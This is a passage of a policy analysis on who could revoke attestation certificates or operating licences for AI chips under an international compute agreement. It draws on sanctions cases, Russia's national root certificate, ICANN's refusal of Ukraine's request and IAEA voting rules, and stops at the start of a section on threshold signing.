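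The White House made dealing with Khan legally dangerous but did not order Microsoft to close his email account, and the company and the court worked out what to do. The different treatment of the four judges suggests that Microsoft had some freedom in how to respond. A chip vendor would probably have similar freedom under a general sanctions order, but much less if the government wrote to it about specific serial numbers.

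The second case involved European sanctions and no action by the vendor's home state. On 18 July 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which the Russian oil company Rosneft owns about 49%. Four days later, Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services. Nayara complained that neither US nor Indian law required this and that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of European rules. It switched to an Indian email provider and sued in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services on about 30 July, before the court ruled.

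Nayara got its services back quickly for reasons that may not apply to chips. It could sue a company with a large business in India, in an Indian court, over a measure that India's government opposed. A Chinese owner of revoked chips might also find a sympathetic court at home, but Nvidia could not obey that court if US law forbade it to restore the certificates. The case also shows that a vendor with operations in many countries may respond to sanctions from any of them. An agreement that restricted only the US government would not cover revocations prompted by other countries' sanctions.

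In a third episode, closer to the chip industry, Commerce told the main suppliers of chip-design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, in late May 2025 that they needed export licences for China. Synopsys halted its sales there. Commerce withdrew the requirement on about 2 July as part of a trade truce in which China was to ease its own controls on rare earths. A reversible cut-off is more useful than a permanent one to a government that wants something to trade away. Nvidia's system already lets the company place a "hold" on a certificate and later lift it, which would suit this kind of bargaining well.

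All three episodes involved ongoing services, which the supplier stopped providing within days or weeks. None disabled hardware that the customer owned or put a rival's defences or largest computing projects at risk. The episodes are good evidence that a government would sometimes use a vendor against a foreign customer, but weaker evidence about what it would do to a nuclear power that could retaliate.

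### China's summons of Nvidia

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for location tracking on exported chips, and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied this and issued its statement against kill switches within days. The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

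The summons came about two weeks after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume. In August, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip, especially for government work, and Nvidia asked some suppliers to stop work on it. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the export-licence requirement stopped sales. In the quarter that ended in October, when sales were legal again, it sold about $50 million worth.

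Fear of remote control does not fully explain the fall. Beijing also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, and accusing foreign chips of having backdoors is a convenient way to steer them. Technical reassurance alone will probably not win China over, since Beijing may have other reasons to keep making the accusation. Still, US lawmakers had given Beijing material for the accusation just by proposing tracking. The Chinese embassy in Washington later denounced the three chip bills too, warning against "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

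### The argument from lost trade

The main reply to these fears is that a government would lose too much by abusing its power. If the United States even once disabled chips that a foreign customer had bought, buyers everywhere would look for another supplier, and Chinese chipmakers would gain the customers and money they need to catch up. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes a similar argument about ordinary export restrictions, saying they push other countries towards Chinese technology and make the United States look like an unreliable partner. The argument should be stronger for revocation, which can ruin the value of an existing data centre, whereas refusing a sale only prevents a future purchase.

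The claim that a single abuse would destroy foreign demand is too strong, though the 2025 cases partly support it. The International Criminal Court and Nayara both turned to other providers, and the H20 lost most of its market without any proven abuse. But Microsoft's total revenue kept growing through 2025. Customers who can't easily replace a product may complain but keep buying it, and the most advanced AI chips have few replacements.

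A simple model shows when the threat of lost trade is enough. Let *T* be what a year of continued trade is worth to the government, and let *q* be the probability that the trade would survive from one year to the next even if the government held back. The total value of holding back is then

*T* + *qT* + *q*²*T* + … = *T* / (1 − *q*).

Let *G* be what the government would gain from a sudden cut-off, and suppose the cut-off ends the trade for good. The government does better by holding back only if *G* < *T* / (1 − *q*).

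Faisal reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion in its latest quarter from sales of less advanced chips in China, or about $9.6 billion a year. If the government counts all of that as its own benefit and puts the chance of the trade continuing each year at 90%, holding back from revocation is worth $96 billion. If it thinks China will soon ban the chips or no longer need them, and lowers that chance to 50%, holding back is worth $19.2 billion. These figures overstate the government's stake in China, because Nvidia's revenue isn't the government's income. They also leave out sales to other countries that a revocation might scare off, which could be worth much more.

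### When restraint fails

The model implies that export controls weaken the deterrent against revocation, because a country that has already stopped most sales to its rival has little trade left to lose. The AI Overwatch Act, the second of the three chip bills, would prohibit sales of the most advanced chips to countries of concern for 18 months and end blanket approvals for exports of other advanced chips to them, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Nvidia has already told investors to expect no revenue from China, Faisal reports. If that continues, the main remaining deterrent is the reaction of third countries such as India or the Gulf states, which might well see a cut-off aimed at China as no threat to themselves.

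A crisis strengthens the incentive to revoke on both sides of the inequality. If a government expects war or a full embargo within months, it expects the trade to end anyway, so *q* falls. The gain from a cut-off, *G*, rises at the same time, because computing power may matter to intelligence, cyber operations and weapons. Governments plan for cut-offs in a crisis. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could remotely disable its chipmaking machines in Taiwan if China invaded. In March 2025, the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images from a US government programme while pressing it to negotiate with Russia, and restored the access within about a week. Ukraine was a partner at war and had far more to lose from the interruption than a company that loses access to its email.

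The size of *G* depends above all on whether the chips need operating licences. Suppose a rival has a million AI chips, 600,000 of them need a licence from an American vendor every 30 days, and the renewal dates are spread evenly. If the vendor stops issuing licences, half of those chips stop within 15 days and all of them within 30, and the rival loses 60% of its computing power. If those chips lose only their certificates, the rival keeps its computing power but loses its proof of compliance, which may hurt it badly in negotiations. Restraint is therefore much more believable under an agreement based only on attestation.

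The lost-trade argument also assumes that buyers would recognise an abuse. A government could have the vendor revoke a few thousand certificates at a time, each time with a plausible story about a stolen key, or respond slowly to requests for new ones. The vendor might lose few customers this way. The people who decide may also bear little of the loss, since a president in a crisis gains from looking decisive, while much of the cost of lost sales falls on the vendor's shareholders.

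Vendors can promise to resist government orders to revoke credentials. Microsoft made a similar pledge in April 2025, when it said it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe. Such a promise offers some protection when the order is public and the courts have time to act. It would do little for an owner whose licences run out in 30 days, unless the chips kept working until the court ruled.

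### Ordering a revocation and forbidding one

A government may order a vendor to revoke credentials that it should leave alone. It may also forbid the vendor to revoke credentials that are compromised. This second danger gets less attention, perhaps because the chips keep working and their owners don't complain.

The vendor's home state could have strong reasons to forbid a revocation. If its intelligence service had stolen a signing key from the vendor and was using it to hide a forbidden training run, the government would want the key to stay valid for as long as possible. The revocation might also affect the home state's laboratories, which could not prove their compliance until they had new certificates. If the state forbade the revocation for either reason, the other parties would keep accepting reports that they should reject.

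Sanctions could have the same effect without anyone intending it. If the United States sanctioned the officials who ran an international verification body, as it sanctioned Khan, an American vendor might be unable to act on their request for a revocation or even send them its evidence. Export controls could also stop a vendor from certifying new keys after a justified revocation. For example, Nvidia might rightly revoke the certificates of 20,000 chips in China after a theft and then want to certify new keys for them. If Commerce refused to allow it, a temporary loss of certification would become permanent.

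Requiring a second government's consent before any revocation would stop Washington from acting alone through Nvidia to revoke the credentials of China's chips. But it would also let either government block the revocation of a stolen key by withholding consent. If any party could revoke on its own, nobody could protect a stolen key this way, but every party could discredit its rivals' chips.

If a government forbids a vendor to revoke an attestation key, a foreign verifier that believes the key is stolen can still stop accepting it, even if the vendor's records list it as valid. This is only a partial workaround, because the verifier must first learn of the theft, and the government may also be able to forbid the vendor to disclose it.

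## Could each country decide for itself which chips to trust?

Each country could decide for itself which chips' reports to accept, because a revocation takes effect only for the verifiers who honour it. Under an agreement that rests on attestation alone, no common authority would have to revoke anything. If state A thinks that someone has copied the keys of 10,000 chips in state B, it can put the chips' serial numbers on its own list and reject their reports. But other countries may continue to accept those reports, and A's list does not stop B from using the chips.

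Today's hardware already allows a country to keep its own list of which chips to trust. The country would run its own verifier, which would check the vendor's certificates as usual and then look the chip up in the list. The country could also accept a chip that the vendor has revoked. The vendor's home state therefore could not make that country distrust another country's chips by having the vendor revoke them, although the country would still need the vendor's reference values for new firmware.

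Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe an agreement of this kind, in which the chips do not enforce the rules and states retaliate if verification fails. They think it would probably be more stable than one whose rules the chips enforce, because a state that detects cheating can abandon its own restraint at once, so the cheater gains a smaller lead. In a rough version of their calculation, a state values winning an AI race at 1.5 times the present balance of power and has a 75% chance of winning if it breaks the agreement first. If defeat and catastrophe count as zero, breaking the agreement is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 times the status quo when the race carries no risk of catastrophe. A risk of just over 11% makes it worth less than the status quo. But quick retaliation is dangerous after a false alarm, and with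 national lists two honest states can interpret the same reports differently.

### One set of reports, two conclusions

Suppose the agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and state B has declared 100,000 chips, each able to sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. B cannot account for 1,000 of them. State A distrusts another 10,000, but state C does not.

| | State A | State C |
|---|---|---|
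| Chips whose reports it accepts | 89,000 | 99,000 |
| Chips it counts as unexplained | 11,000 | 1,000 |
| Most that the unexplained chips could do in a year | 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations | 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations |
| Could they have broken the limit? | Yes | No |

If the keys in B's declared chips are sound, C can conclude that those chips did not carry out a forbidden run that year. A cannot rule out such a run, but its list is not evidence that B trained anything.

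The dispute begins when A uses its list to justify a request, such as for an inspection. B will want to see the evidence, but A may have learned of the copied keys from an agent inside the laboratory and be unable to prove it without exposing the agent. B can then object that any state could get into B's data centres just by distrusting some chips, and may distrust 10,000 of A's chips in return. If A stops sending its own reports in protest, C will probably regard A as the first to break the agreement.

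A country loses almost nothing by adding a chip to its list of distrusted chips, so the agreement would have to say what the country may do after listing one. A right to examine a random sample might be enough in some cases. If 5% of the disputed chips showed signs of tampering, examining 60 of them at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one that did. Examination would not reveal whether someone had copied a chip's keys at the factory, because copying leaves no mark on the chip.

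C may also be unable to judge for itself. A country without a large intelligence service would probably copy an ally's list, so the lists would reflect existing alliances more than the evidence.

### Several authorities for one device key

A verifier that keeps its own list still starts from the vendor's certificates. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, is drafting a standard that would loosen this dependence. Several authorities could certify the same chip's identity, and each verifier would rely on the root key of the authority it prefers. The draft credits engineers from AMD, Nvidia, Google and Broadcom. They had data-centre operators and their tenants in mind rather than rival states, but the method would be much the same:

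1. The new authority sends the chip a fresh random number and asks it to put forward a key for certification.
2. The chip signs its answer with a key that the authority can already check, normally through the vendor's certificates.
3. The authority signs its own certificate for the chip's key, and the chip stores it beside the vendor's.
4. A verifier that later asks for a report specifies which authority's certificate it wants.

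The authority has to trust the vendor only at the second step. If a thief stole the vendor's root key a year later, chips that A had already certified would still pass A's checks.

Between rivals, that second step is the weak point. If the chips are already in B, then B could use an ordinary computer to answer with a stolen key that the vendor once certified, and A would certify that computer as a genuine chip. A would do better to certify the chips before they leave the factory. Some designs also let the owner burn an extra random number into the chip on arrival, so that a thief who read the factory secret earlier cannot work out the final key. In B's data centre, though, B would burn in that number.

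B would have other ways to cheat. An authority can tie its certificate to particular firmware or owner settings. If these change, the chip derives a different key, and the certificate stops working until they are changed back. B could disable a chip's certificate this way for a month and claim the chip was under maintenance. If B extracts a key that several authorities have certified, the copied key passes under all their certificates until each authority finds out and revokes its own. The draft standard does not cover revocation, and several of its sections are still marked "TODO".

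This would not work on some of Nvidia's current network devices, because Nvidia does not support other authorities' certificates on them. Country A could still get part of the benefit by keeping its own register of public keys from chips it had examined and accepting reports only from those chips. That would protect A against later changes to Nvidia's certificates, but not against someone who had copied the secret fused into a chip during manufacture.

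### Russia's national root certificate

The web has long let verifiers choose whom to trust. A website proves its identity with a certificate, and each browser maker decides which root keys to accept. In Russia, foreign certificate authorities began withdrawing in 2022, and the state started certifying the country's sites itself.

After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, certificate authorities including DigiCert and Thawte dropped sanctioned Russian customers and revoked certificates belonging to banks. In March 2022, the Russian government launched its own root certificate. Only two browsers, Yandex and Atom, accepted it at first, according to TechRadar's *Russia creates its own TLS certificate authority to bypass sanctions*. In *Russia preparing for MitM* (2022), a discussion on Mozilla's security-policy list, one participant proposed that Firefox accept the root only for .ru addresses. Another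 replied that browsers would not include a root that failed the industry's technical and policy requirements. Mediazona's *HTTPState* reported in August 2026 that no major browser trusted it yet.

For four years this did limited harm, because the banks bought certificates from GlobalSign, a Japanese authority. In June 2026, GlobalSign began revoking the banks' certificates too. Its Russian arm blamed new rules from the industry's standards forum, which in effect required certificate authorities to screen customers against sanctions lists, according to TechRadar's *Russian websites could soon be easy pickings for hackers*. The banks moved to HARICA, a Greek academic authority, which at first refused to revoke their certificates because it was not "the competent authority to make these legal attributions". By late July those certificates also appeared to be gone, and the banks switched to TrustAsia,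 a Chinese authority. Within days, seven large banks had moved to the Russian state's root.

CNews' *Chrome и Firefox перестанут открывать еще 11 тысяч российских сайтов. Лишают SSL-сертификатов* (2026) reported in November that foreign certificate authorities had revoked about 11,000 Russian certificates since the summer. People using Chrome, Safari or Edge saw security warnings or could not open some sites, according to Meduza's *‘It’s safe, and it won’t affect your device’* (2026). The national payment system then switched to state certificates, and BFM.ru's *НСПК переходит на российские сертификаты безопасности* (2026) warned that from 19 November customers paying through a foreign browser might see a message saying the connection was not secure.

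Users can avoid the warnings by installing the state's root certificate, but this makes them less secure. Their devices will then accept certificates the state issues for any site, including a foreign email service. The Russian state also controls filtering equipment on the networks that carry the traffic, so it could impersonate the site and read the messages. Kommersant's *Банки предложили ввести обязательную установку сертификатов от Минцифры на телефоны* (2026) reported that in October, Russia's banking association asked the government to make installation on phones compulsory.

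Many apps already include the root without asking the user. Tolley, Morse and Crandall (2026), in *Beyond OS Trust Stores*, examined 1,394 Android apps from RuStore, a Russian app store, and found the state's root or its subordinate certificate in 28.6% of them. Among the 100 most popular apps, those that included it accounted for 81.4% of downloads. The researchers inspected the files without running the apps, so they could not tell how many apps rely on the certificate, and they did not find that anyone had intercepted traffic. Browser makers considered the risk of interception serious enough to block a similar root from Kazakhstan in 2019, even on devices whose owners had installed it.

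Russia's root worked mainly with software that Russian companies wrote or Russian users could reconfigure. B could likewise certify its own chips and satisfy domestic cloud customers, but it would not persuade A. B would be worse off than Russia in this respect, because most of a Russian bank's customers are Russian, whereas under a compute agreement B mainly needs to convince its rival. Chips are also harder to move between authorities than websites, whose operators can generate a new key at any time.

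The case also suggests that having several authorities protects an owner only while they act independently. Losing DigiCert and Thawte was manageable as long as GlobalSign would issue certificates instead. Sanctions and a common industry rule then removed the alternatives one after another.

### Licences from the host state

Neither a distrust list nor a second certificate can stop a chip, so some proposals add operating licences. Aarne and Petrie consider a design in which each chip needs its own licence, signed by the government of the country where the chip is supposed to run. Country B would license the chips in B, so no foreign government could shut them down by withholding a signature. But B would gain a good deal of power over its own companies and might abuse it.

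Host-state licensing is meant to help with what Aarne and Petrie call the "missing chips problem". B could report 10,000 chips lost and use them in a secret data centre. The excuse is plausible only if chips sometimes go missing. If one in a thousand disappears each year, B should lose about 100 of its 100,000, so other states might believe a reported loss of 150 but would find 10,000 absurd. If B could prove that it was refusing licences to the missing chips, the other states would have less reason to care where those chips were.

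But proving it is difficult. The chip checks only that B signed the licence, so B could sign one in private and carry it to the secret site on a memory stick. To prevent this, the chip would have to reject any licence that B had not also entered in a record open to the other states. Aarne and Petrie describe another mechanism, in which a chip runs only near an authorised "landmark" server. This prevents the government from singling out one company's chips at a shared site, but B could put a landmark in the secret data centre.

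AI chips do not yet have such licences. If they did, B would also have to trust that the vendor had not secretly designed the chips to accept a second key. Scher and Thiergart raise a similar worry about data centres that rivals would both have to trust, since any company in the supply chain might have introduced a weakness. They think the rivals might need years of collaboration to build that trust.

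### Paired processors from rival blocs

If neither side trusts the other's security processor, the device could carry one from each. In this design, also from Aarne and Petrie, each bloc designs and makes a processor to the same specification. Everything passes through both processors, and the device locks if their outputs differ. If B had built a backdoor into its own processor to approve forbidden training, A's processor would still reject it. Countries outside the two blocs could also rely on the pair, as long as they did not expect the blocs to collude.

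The pair protects much better against false approval than against sabotage. Approving a forbidden computation takes two corrupt processors, but either one can lock the device by giving a wrong answer. A could build a hidden trigger into its processor and use it to lock B's chips in a crisis. If each processor failed in one device per thousand every year, ordinary faults would lock about 200 of B's 100,000 devices, and B might not notice that A had tested its trigger on a few more.

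Aarne and Petrie see a related danger in having A build the only security processor for B's chips, since A could exploit a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism. They think having A and B build parts for each other's chips suits the tamper-proof enclosure better, because each would want to make one that the other could not open.

Paired processors would still need an enclosure that both blocs trusted, to protect the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures from different makers, and leave the details of integrating the processors to later work. They hope the cost would be tolerable, with security rising from perhaps 5% of the chip's cost to 10%.

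No AI chip on sale works this way. Open-source security processors such as OpenTitan and Caliptra could give both blocs a design to inspect, and Petrie and colleagues want the whole mechanism to be open to audit. But a factory could still build a chip that differs from the published design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists checking a scanned chip against its published design among the open research problems. Until someone solves it, each bloc would have to partly trust the other's factory. Randomly examining one device in a thousand would help, since it gives a 63% chance of catching at least one from an altered batch of 1,000.

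### When the host state is the suspect

National choice works best among a few states that can each gather their own evidence and withhold something the others want. If country A rejects country B's reports, and B wants A to keep limiting its AI training, B has a reason to let inspectors in. No vendor or foreign government can force A to believe a false report or stop B's chips from running. This arrangement may well be enough for an agreement based on attestation.

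Letting each country decide for itself fails when country B no longer needs country A's trust. Suppose B has 40 days left in a secret training run that it expects to be decisive. Even if A distrusts every chip in B on the first day, the run will finish. Host-state licensing doesn't help, because B will renew the licences itself. Aarne and Petrie also mention a version in which a licence from any one of several major states is enough. This would protect B from a hostile shutdown, but if B were one of those states, it could keep its own chips running even if the others objected.

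Paired processors could stop the run if A's processor identified the computation as forbidden. Otherwise, A could intervene only with the kind of hidden trigger that would have made B refuse the chips. Stopping chips against the host state's will requires someone outside that state to have a power it cannot overrule. B is unlikely to accept A holding that power alone, but might accept an arrangement in which A could act only together with other states, through a common body in which B also had a say.

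## Could an international body hold the power?

States could give an international body the power to revoke certificates, and some existing institutions work in a similar way. Giving it the power to stop chips would be much harder. The United States and China would each want a veto over such decisions, which would make the body of little use when either country was the suspect. The main proposals for governing AI chips internationally cover inspections, training limits and exports, but none sets out how anyone would revoke a device credential.

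### Who would decide

Aarne and Petrie describe an international body whose main work is technical. It would agree on a standard design for the chips' security hardware, oversee the factories, and keep a register of chips and data centres. A small set of "approvers", each a major state or a group of states, would decide what the chips may do. A chip would accept new rules only if every approver had signed them, so each approver would have a veto.

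As Aarne and Petrie point out, the approver most tolerant of risk would then determine how strict the rules were. If revocations worked the same way, the state least convinced by the evidence would decide whether a stolen key stayed valid. Aarne and Petrie do not extend the scheme to revocations. Their closest suggestion is that chips found away from their registered location could be refused renewal of their operating licences. In the version where a licence from any one of several major states is enough, each of those states could veto disabling a chip by renewing its licence.

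*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. The treaty's Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. A technical body under a Director-General would track chips and monitor training runs, but either Council member could veto its decisions. Verification could include a remote switch that lets the Council disable chips if it cannot confirm that they comply.

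In practice, this switch would work mainly against other countries, because China and the United States would each have to consent before the Council disabled one of their own data centres. Surprise inspections of suspected sites also need both members' approval. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, "mutual killswitches" that would let each country permanently shut off the other's clusters. They left it out of the treaty to keep deterrence to a minimum.

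None of the treaty's fifteen articles mentions revoking a credential. The Director-General could make some urgent changes alone for 30 days, but only to the training limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. These powers don't cover revoking a credential after a signing key is stolen. The technical body might treat a revocation as a change in its verification methods, but either Council member could veto such a change. The omission of revocation is understandable, since the treaty would at first rely on on-site inspectors rather than attestation.

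*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement among the countries that dominate the advanced chip supply chain: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A separate International AI Agency would set standards and monitor compliance, and members of the Agreement would sell large quantities of the best chips only to states that met those standards. Belfield expects the Agency to consist of US allies, without China. Members of the Agreement could also require chips that slow down or stop unless a "counterparty" keeps signing a certificate, which amounts to an operating licence. Belfield does not say who the counterparty would be or how the members would vote.

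| Proposal | Members | Voting rule | Power over chips | Revocation of credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aarne and Petrie | Major states or blocs as approvers | Unanimity for new rules and, in one version, for disabling chips | Rules that the chips enforce; operating licences in some versions | Not covered |
| Scher and colleagues | Open to all states, with the US and China in charge | Both must agree, and either can veto | Remote disabling; orders to power down | Not covered |
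| Belfield | The US and chip-producing allies | None given | Refusal of exports; certificates without which chips stop | Not covered |

### Keys, staff and evidence

A body that only revoked certificates could start with chips already in use, because the chips would not have to change. It would publish a signed list of revoked certificates, and the parties would agree to require their verifiers to check it.

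Stopping chips takes more preparation, because a chip must be able to check the signature on an order. In Aarne and Petrie's design, the factory stores the approvers' public keys in each chip's security processor during assembly. Chips made earlier would lack those keys and could not check the body's signatures. Scher and colleagues expect the necessary hardware mechanisms to take another two to five years to develop, and retrofitting existing chips to take one to two years after that if the parties already know where the chips are. Membership would also be slow to change. If India became an approver five years later, every chip in use would need an update that added India's key, and the existing approvers would presumably all have to sign it.

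Someone at the factory could secretly install an extra key, so the body would have to watch the assembly line. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each major bloc keep a representative on site, and that the machines be unable to make a different design without the body's authorisation. Finished security processors would go at random to testing facilities that the manufacturer does not run.

Much of this would have to happen in Taiwan, where TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and would be very unlikely to accept Taiwan as a member. Scher and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent. It inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has said it considers itself bound by the treaty's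 principles.

The body would also need staff who could tell a stolen key from a harmless fault. An outside engineer trying to explain the failures of Nvidia's repaired Hopper GPUs independently, for example, would have needed the repair history, the firmware's source code and probably a laboratory that could open a chip. Most people with the right experience work for the vendors, so the body would have to hire from the companies it was judging. US export law also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export, so Nvidia might need a US licence to show its designs to a Chinese engineer on the body's staff.

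Getting evidence from a vendor that wants to hide a theft would be harder still. The draft treaty protects employees, contractors and suppliers who report violations, and it voids any contract that forbids them to do so. But a vendor that hides the theft of a signing key may not have violated the treaty. An Nvidia engineer who reported the theft might therefore have no protection, unless the parties also required vendors to report stolen keys.

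Even an honest vendor might hesitate to report a flaw. The treaty requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China for verification efforts that build on their intelligence services. A vendor that reported an unrepaired flaw would in effect be telling those services how to exploit it. A body that handled revocations would need permission to withhold such details from its members until the vendor had fixed the flaw, and governments used to seeing everything may not agree to that.

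### ICANN's refusal

The internet already depends on technical bodies that governments have pressed to take sides. ICANN, a Californian non-profit corporation, coordinates the world's domain names. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked it for sanctions against Russia. Fedorov (2022), a Ukrainian minister, called the need urgent. Ukraine wanted ICANN to revoke the Russian domains .ru, .рф and .su, have the certificates for websites under them revoked, and shut down some of the internet's root servers in Russia, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off*. Ukraine separately asked RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, to withdraw the addresses of its Russian members, according to CircleID's *Ukrainian Representatives to ICANN Ask for Russia’s Domain to Be Revoked*.

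ICANN refused two days later. Its president, Göran Marby, wrote that globally agreed policies did not allow it to disconnect a country's domain on its own initiative. For such domains, ICANN mostly checks requests from authorised parties in the country itself, according to his letter, quoted in InternetNews.me's *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains* (2022). Marby added that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority" and existed to keep the internet working, as quoted in Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask*. ICANN also could not revoke the websites' certificates, because other organisations issue them. RIPE NCC's board also restated its neutrality, and the Russian domains stayed in operation.

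ICANN's refusal is good evidence that a technical body can turn down a government that has much of the world's sympathy. But ICANN is a poor model for a revocation body, because it could stay neutral by doing nothing. If a revocation body acted on a country's chips only at that country's request, it would never revoke a key that the country was using to cheat. To be neutral, it would have to apply the same standard of evidence to every party and act on the result, even when this helped one side.

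### The law where the body sits

RIPE NCC, a private association based in Amsterdam, has had to deal with orders from its own government, whereas ICANN was refusing a foreign one. On 8 November 2011, Dutch police ordered RIPE NCC to lock the registrations of four blocks of internet addresses until 22 March 2012 (RIPE NCC's *Update on police order of 8 November* gives both dates). The addresses were linked to Rove Digital, an Estonian company whose operators had used malicious software to redirect the web traffic of infected computers.

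The order began in New York. According to an English translation that RIPE NCC put online, a US district judge had issued a decree five days earlier that affected address registries worldwide, and US authorities had then asked the Dutch for help. The North American registry, in Virginia, seems to have cooperated without question, as the Internet Governance Project noted. RIPE NCC complied at first, but after its lawyers advised that the police had lacked sufficient legal grounds, it unlocked the addresses on 10 January 2012, ten weeks early. It also went to court to clarify the procedure the police had used, and a hearing was set for 29 November 2012, according to Senki's *RIPE NCC Responds to the Rove Digital/DNS Changer Re-allocations*.

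Resisting the order carried a risk. RIPE NCC later made the addresses available to new users while 200,000 to 300,000 computers were still infected. Dark Reading's *Some 'Operation Ghost Click' IP Addresses Back From The Dead* quoted a volunteer in the clean-up who warned that anyone who obtained the addresses could take over those computers again. A revocation body could face a similar choice if a local court ordered it, on doubtful legal grounds, to revoke a certificate whose key might really have leaked.

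RIPE NCC is less able to resist sanctions. The Dutch authorities treat internet addresses as economic resources, so RIPE NCC has to freeze the registrations of members under European sanctions. Those members can keep using their addresses but cannot transfer them or obtain more. A similar freeze on device certificates would be fairly mild, since existing certificates would stay valid, but a freeze on operating licences would eventually stop the chips from running.

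An intergovernmental body could have better legal protection. The IAEA, for example, has an agreement with Austria that shields it from lawsuits and searches at its headquarters in Vienna. The draft treaty for superintelligence neither names a headquarters nor provides for immunity. Immunity granted by a host country also wouldn't bind other countries. The International Criminal Court has a similar agreement with the Netherlands, but its prosecutor still lost a Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions. A revocation body would have to run its signing equipment and status service without relying on suppliers that one member could order to withdraw.

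### A majority vote or a veto

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members, each with one vote and none with a veto. It decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting and a few, including the budget, by a two-thirds majority. The UN Security Council has 15 members and needs nine votes for a substantive decision, which any of the five permanent members can veto.

Whether members hold a veto can decide whether a finding passes. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against the finding, and either could have vetoed it in the Security Council. In March 2024, thirteen members of the Security Council voted to extend the work of the panel of experts monitoring sanctions on North Korea. Russia cast the only vote against, which vetoed the extension, and the panel had to close. It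 had been examining suspected arms transfers from North Korea to Russia.

A veto over revocations would likewise let a suspect protect its own stolen key. The UN Charter partly addresses this problem by requiring a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on peaceful settlement, though not when it votes on enforcement. A compute agreement could go further and bar a host state from voting on its own chips. But if the agreement's Council included only the United States and China, each would decide alone about the other's chips, so the rule makes sense only in a larger body.

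States tolerate majority voting at the IAEA partly because the Board has little direct power. It can call on a state to comply, curtail the Agency's assistance, and report the case to the Security Council, where permanent members hold a veto. A government that loses the vote still controls its reactors. Revoking a certificate resembles a finding by the Board, because it damages a state's credibility but leaves its computers running. Major states might therefore accept a majority vote on certificates. They are much less likely to accept one on operating licences, because revoking a licence could stop their computers from running.

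Even then, a majority could abuse its position. Aarne and Petrie warn that other states could collude against one that lacked the votes to block them, for example to make a leading AI developer share its technology. They think major states would probably insist on a veto for this reason. A state might accept majority rule if it were unsure enough whether it would ever be outvoted. The United States and China can hardly be that unsure, because each directs most of its suspicion at the other.

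### Why smaller states might join

Some smaller states could bargain for a vote, because a body that wanted its keys in every new chip would need their cooperation. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the specialised memory that AI chips need. Belfield compares the chip supply chain, where many steps have only one manufacturer, with nuclear technology, where each controlled item has between 6 and 59.

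Most other states would join to get chips. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside it. A country that tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions and, as a last resort, military attack, whether or not it had joined. Smaller members would have little influence. The Council could invite them to its debates, but they would have no vote, and amendments would take effect for everybody once the United States and China agreed.

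Belfield's agreement relies on a similar incentive. Refusing new chips is effective because old ones soon become outdated, so even a country with a large stock has to keep buying. Belfield concedes that critics could call the arrangement unfair because it allows only some to have a dangerous capability. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many advanced chips, might resent the limits.

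The Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that many states will accept an unequal bargain if they get enough from it. It has 191 parties but recognises only five as nuclear-weapon states. The others received a promise of help with civilian nuclear power and some assurance that their neighbours would not build the bomb. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left. The treaty also gave the great powers no way to shut down other members' reactors. A country whose chips needed licences from a foreign council would be giving up more, since its banks and hospitals might come to depend on those chips.

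Aarne and Petrie's proposal would give smaller states more say than the draft treaty would, because they could act together as one approver. Suppose 60 states shared that role and decided by majority, and one approver's licence was enough to keep a chip running. If the great powers refused to renew a member's licences, the member would need 31 of the 60 votes, including its own, to renew them. That protection is much weaker than the veto an individual great power would have.

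## How does threshold signing divide the power to revoke?

Threshold signing would let the members of an international body enforce their voting rule mathematically, without trusting an official to count the votes. Each signer holds a share of one private key, and producing a signature requires shares from any *k* of the *n* signers. If the rule is five of seven, someone who takes over the body's computers cannot sign a revocation without five signers. But under the same rule, any three signers can block a revocation that the other four want, and raising *k* to prevent abuse makes blocking easier.

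### Splitting a key into shares

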